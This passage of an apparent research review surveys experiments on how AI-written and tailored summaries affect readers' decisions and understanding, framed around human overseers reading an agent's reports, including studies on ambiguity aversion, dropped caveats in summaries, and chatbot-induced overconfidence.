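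Other readers may realize that they don't know the rule. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) point out in *Value of Partial Information* that Blackwell's theorem assumes decision-makers know how states give rise to messages. They consider people who know this only partly and may dislike the resulting ambiguity. In one of their examples, a person guesses which of two urns is the true one, and a correct guess is worth 1. One urn contains six green balls, three blue and one of unknown colour. The other contains two green, five blue and three of unknown colour. Without further information, guessing is worth 0.5. Seeing the colour of a ball drawn from the true urn raises this to about 0.6 for a moderately cautious person.

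If there are ten more balls whose colour and urn are both unknown, a person who dislikes ambiguity enough may prefer not to see the draw. The unknown balls are like cases in which an overseer has no idea what the agent would have written. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko also cite a 2023 experiment in which most participants who disliked ambiguity placed a negative value on information. An overseer who refuses to read an agent's summary may therefore be doing so because of a dislike of ambiguity rather than laziness.

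People do not always become more suspicious of a one-sided summary. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,200 participants that compared AI search summaries emphasizing harms with ones emphasizing health benefits. Participants found the summaries emphasizing harms more useful, but there was no detectable difference in how much they trusted the two kinds.

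### Experiments with tailored summaries

Readers can't easily guess how a language model selects what to include in a summary, and the selection differs between models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had several models summarize the same company reports under the same length limit. Some summaries made the outlook seem better than the full report did, others made it seem worse, and the pattern varied by model.

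To measure the effect on decisions, Lee and colleagues asked two other language models to judge each company's prospects as good, neutral or bad, once from the full text and once from a summary about 4% as long. The table gives their results for 300 sections of quarterly filings from large US companies.

| What the judging model read | Judgements that changed |
|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% |
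| A summary of the most important facts | 31.5% |
| A summary that kept the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each fact | 21.2% |
| The better of two such summaries, after an agent checked them against the source | 19.5% |

The ordinary summaries tended to keep headline results and drop qualifications. Facts that put the results in context made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. An agent can therefore make its summaries more faithful by keeping the caveats, without knowing its reader's values. But the readers in this study were language models, so the size of the effect on people could be quite different.

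Telling the writer what the reader has to do can also save space. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) compared exhaustive handover reports with reports written for the recipient's task. The typical task-specific report contained 52% of the available facts, compared with 68% for the exhaustive report, and their estimated usefulness did not differ significantly. The study did not test whether the shorter reports helped real recipients.

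*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding directly. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical research. They then asked a chatbot about three other pieces of research, and a language model used their questions to write a personal summary of each. The average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personal ones. Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personal summaries, and thirteen scored lower.

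These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The expert summaries always came first, and the personal ones also differed in length, style and author. The participants made no decisions. In a separate test, giving GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader made its added explanations harder to verify. The researchers' automated check could verify 51% of them, down from 64% without the profile.

Asking questions may not help by itself. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, had 264 accounting students answer questions about two companies' earnings. Some typed questions to a chatbot, some read the same AI answers as ordinary text, and the rest worked without AI. On a ten-question quiz afterwards, the chatbot users averaged 6.05, the text readers 6.65, and those without AI 4.62. But the chatbot users rated their own ability highest. In a later experiment, this kind of overconfidence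 made people more willing to invest after a complex task.

Croom gave everyone the same questions to answer, so the study removed the main benefit of asking, which is choosing what to learn about. The study still suggests that an overseer who has questioned an agent at length may feel better informed than they are.

Another experiment measured forecasts and investment choices. *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* (LeCompte) describes a 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues in which people read either transcripts of company earnings calls or AI summaries written for experts or for beginners. The trial's registered plan, *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions* (Muhn, 2024), called for randomly assigning 1,800 participants to the three versions. Compared with the transcripts, summaries suited to the reader's expertise improved the accuracy of earnings forecasts by 18% for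 sophisticated investors and 7% for others. MIT News relays a report that investors who used the summaries also earned higher returns.

This is better evidence about decisions than a comprehension test, but a comparison with full transcripts can't separate the benefit of tailoring from the benefit of having any summary. The researchers also tailored the summaries to what readers knew, not to what they wanted. A more direct test would give some participants the cost reader's payoffs and others the harm reader's, then compare a generic summary with an equally long answer to a question each participant chose.

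People who choose their own questions may look for support for what they already think. *The Double-Edged Mind* reports an experiment in which 374 people made investment decisions for real rewards with a chatbot, a keyword search engine or no extra source. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. The study also found that chatbots strengthened the tendency to seek confirmation. An overseer who already likes a proposal might ask only about its advantages, and truthful answers from the agent would not correct this.

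Many other studies of tailored summaries measured only what people thought of them. For *SUMFORU* (2025), three annotators ranked shopping summaries for ten cases, and for *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), five annotators rated and ranked meeting summaries. Both groups preferred the tailored versions. *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026) found that personalized summaries increased satisfaction and confidence, but attributes this partly to users having less text to read. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) cites studies from 2000 and 2003 in which web users rated summaries focused on their query more useful than generic ones. Such ratings are weak evidence of better decisions. In Chan and colleagues' study, readers' ratings of the summaries barely correlated with how well they understood them.

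Ratings are better evidence of how people like to be consulted. *GazeSummary* (2026) compared ordinary summaries with ones based on where readers had looked and ones based on paragraphs they had picked. Participants found both tailored kinds more useful. Picking paragraphs took more time and effort than eye tracking, but most participants ranked it first because it gave them more control.
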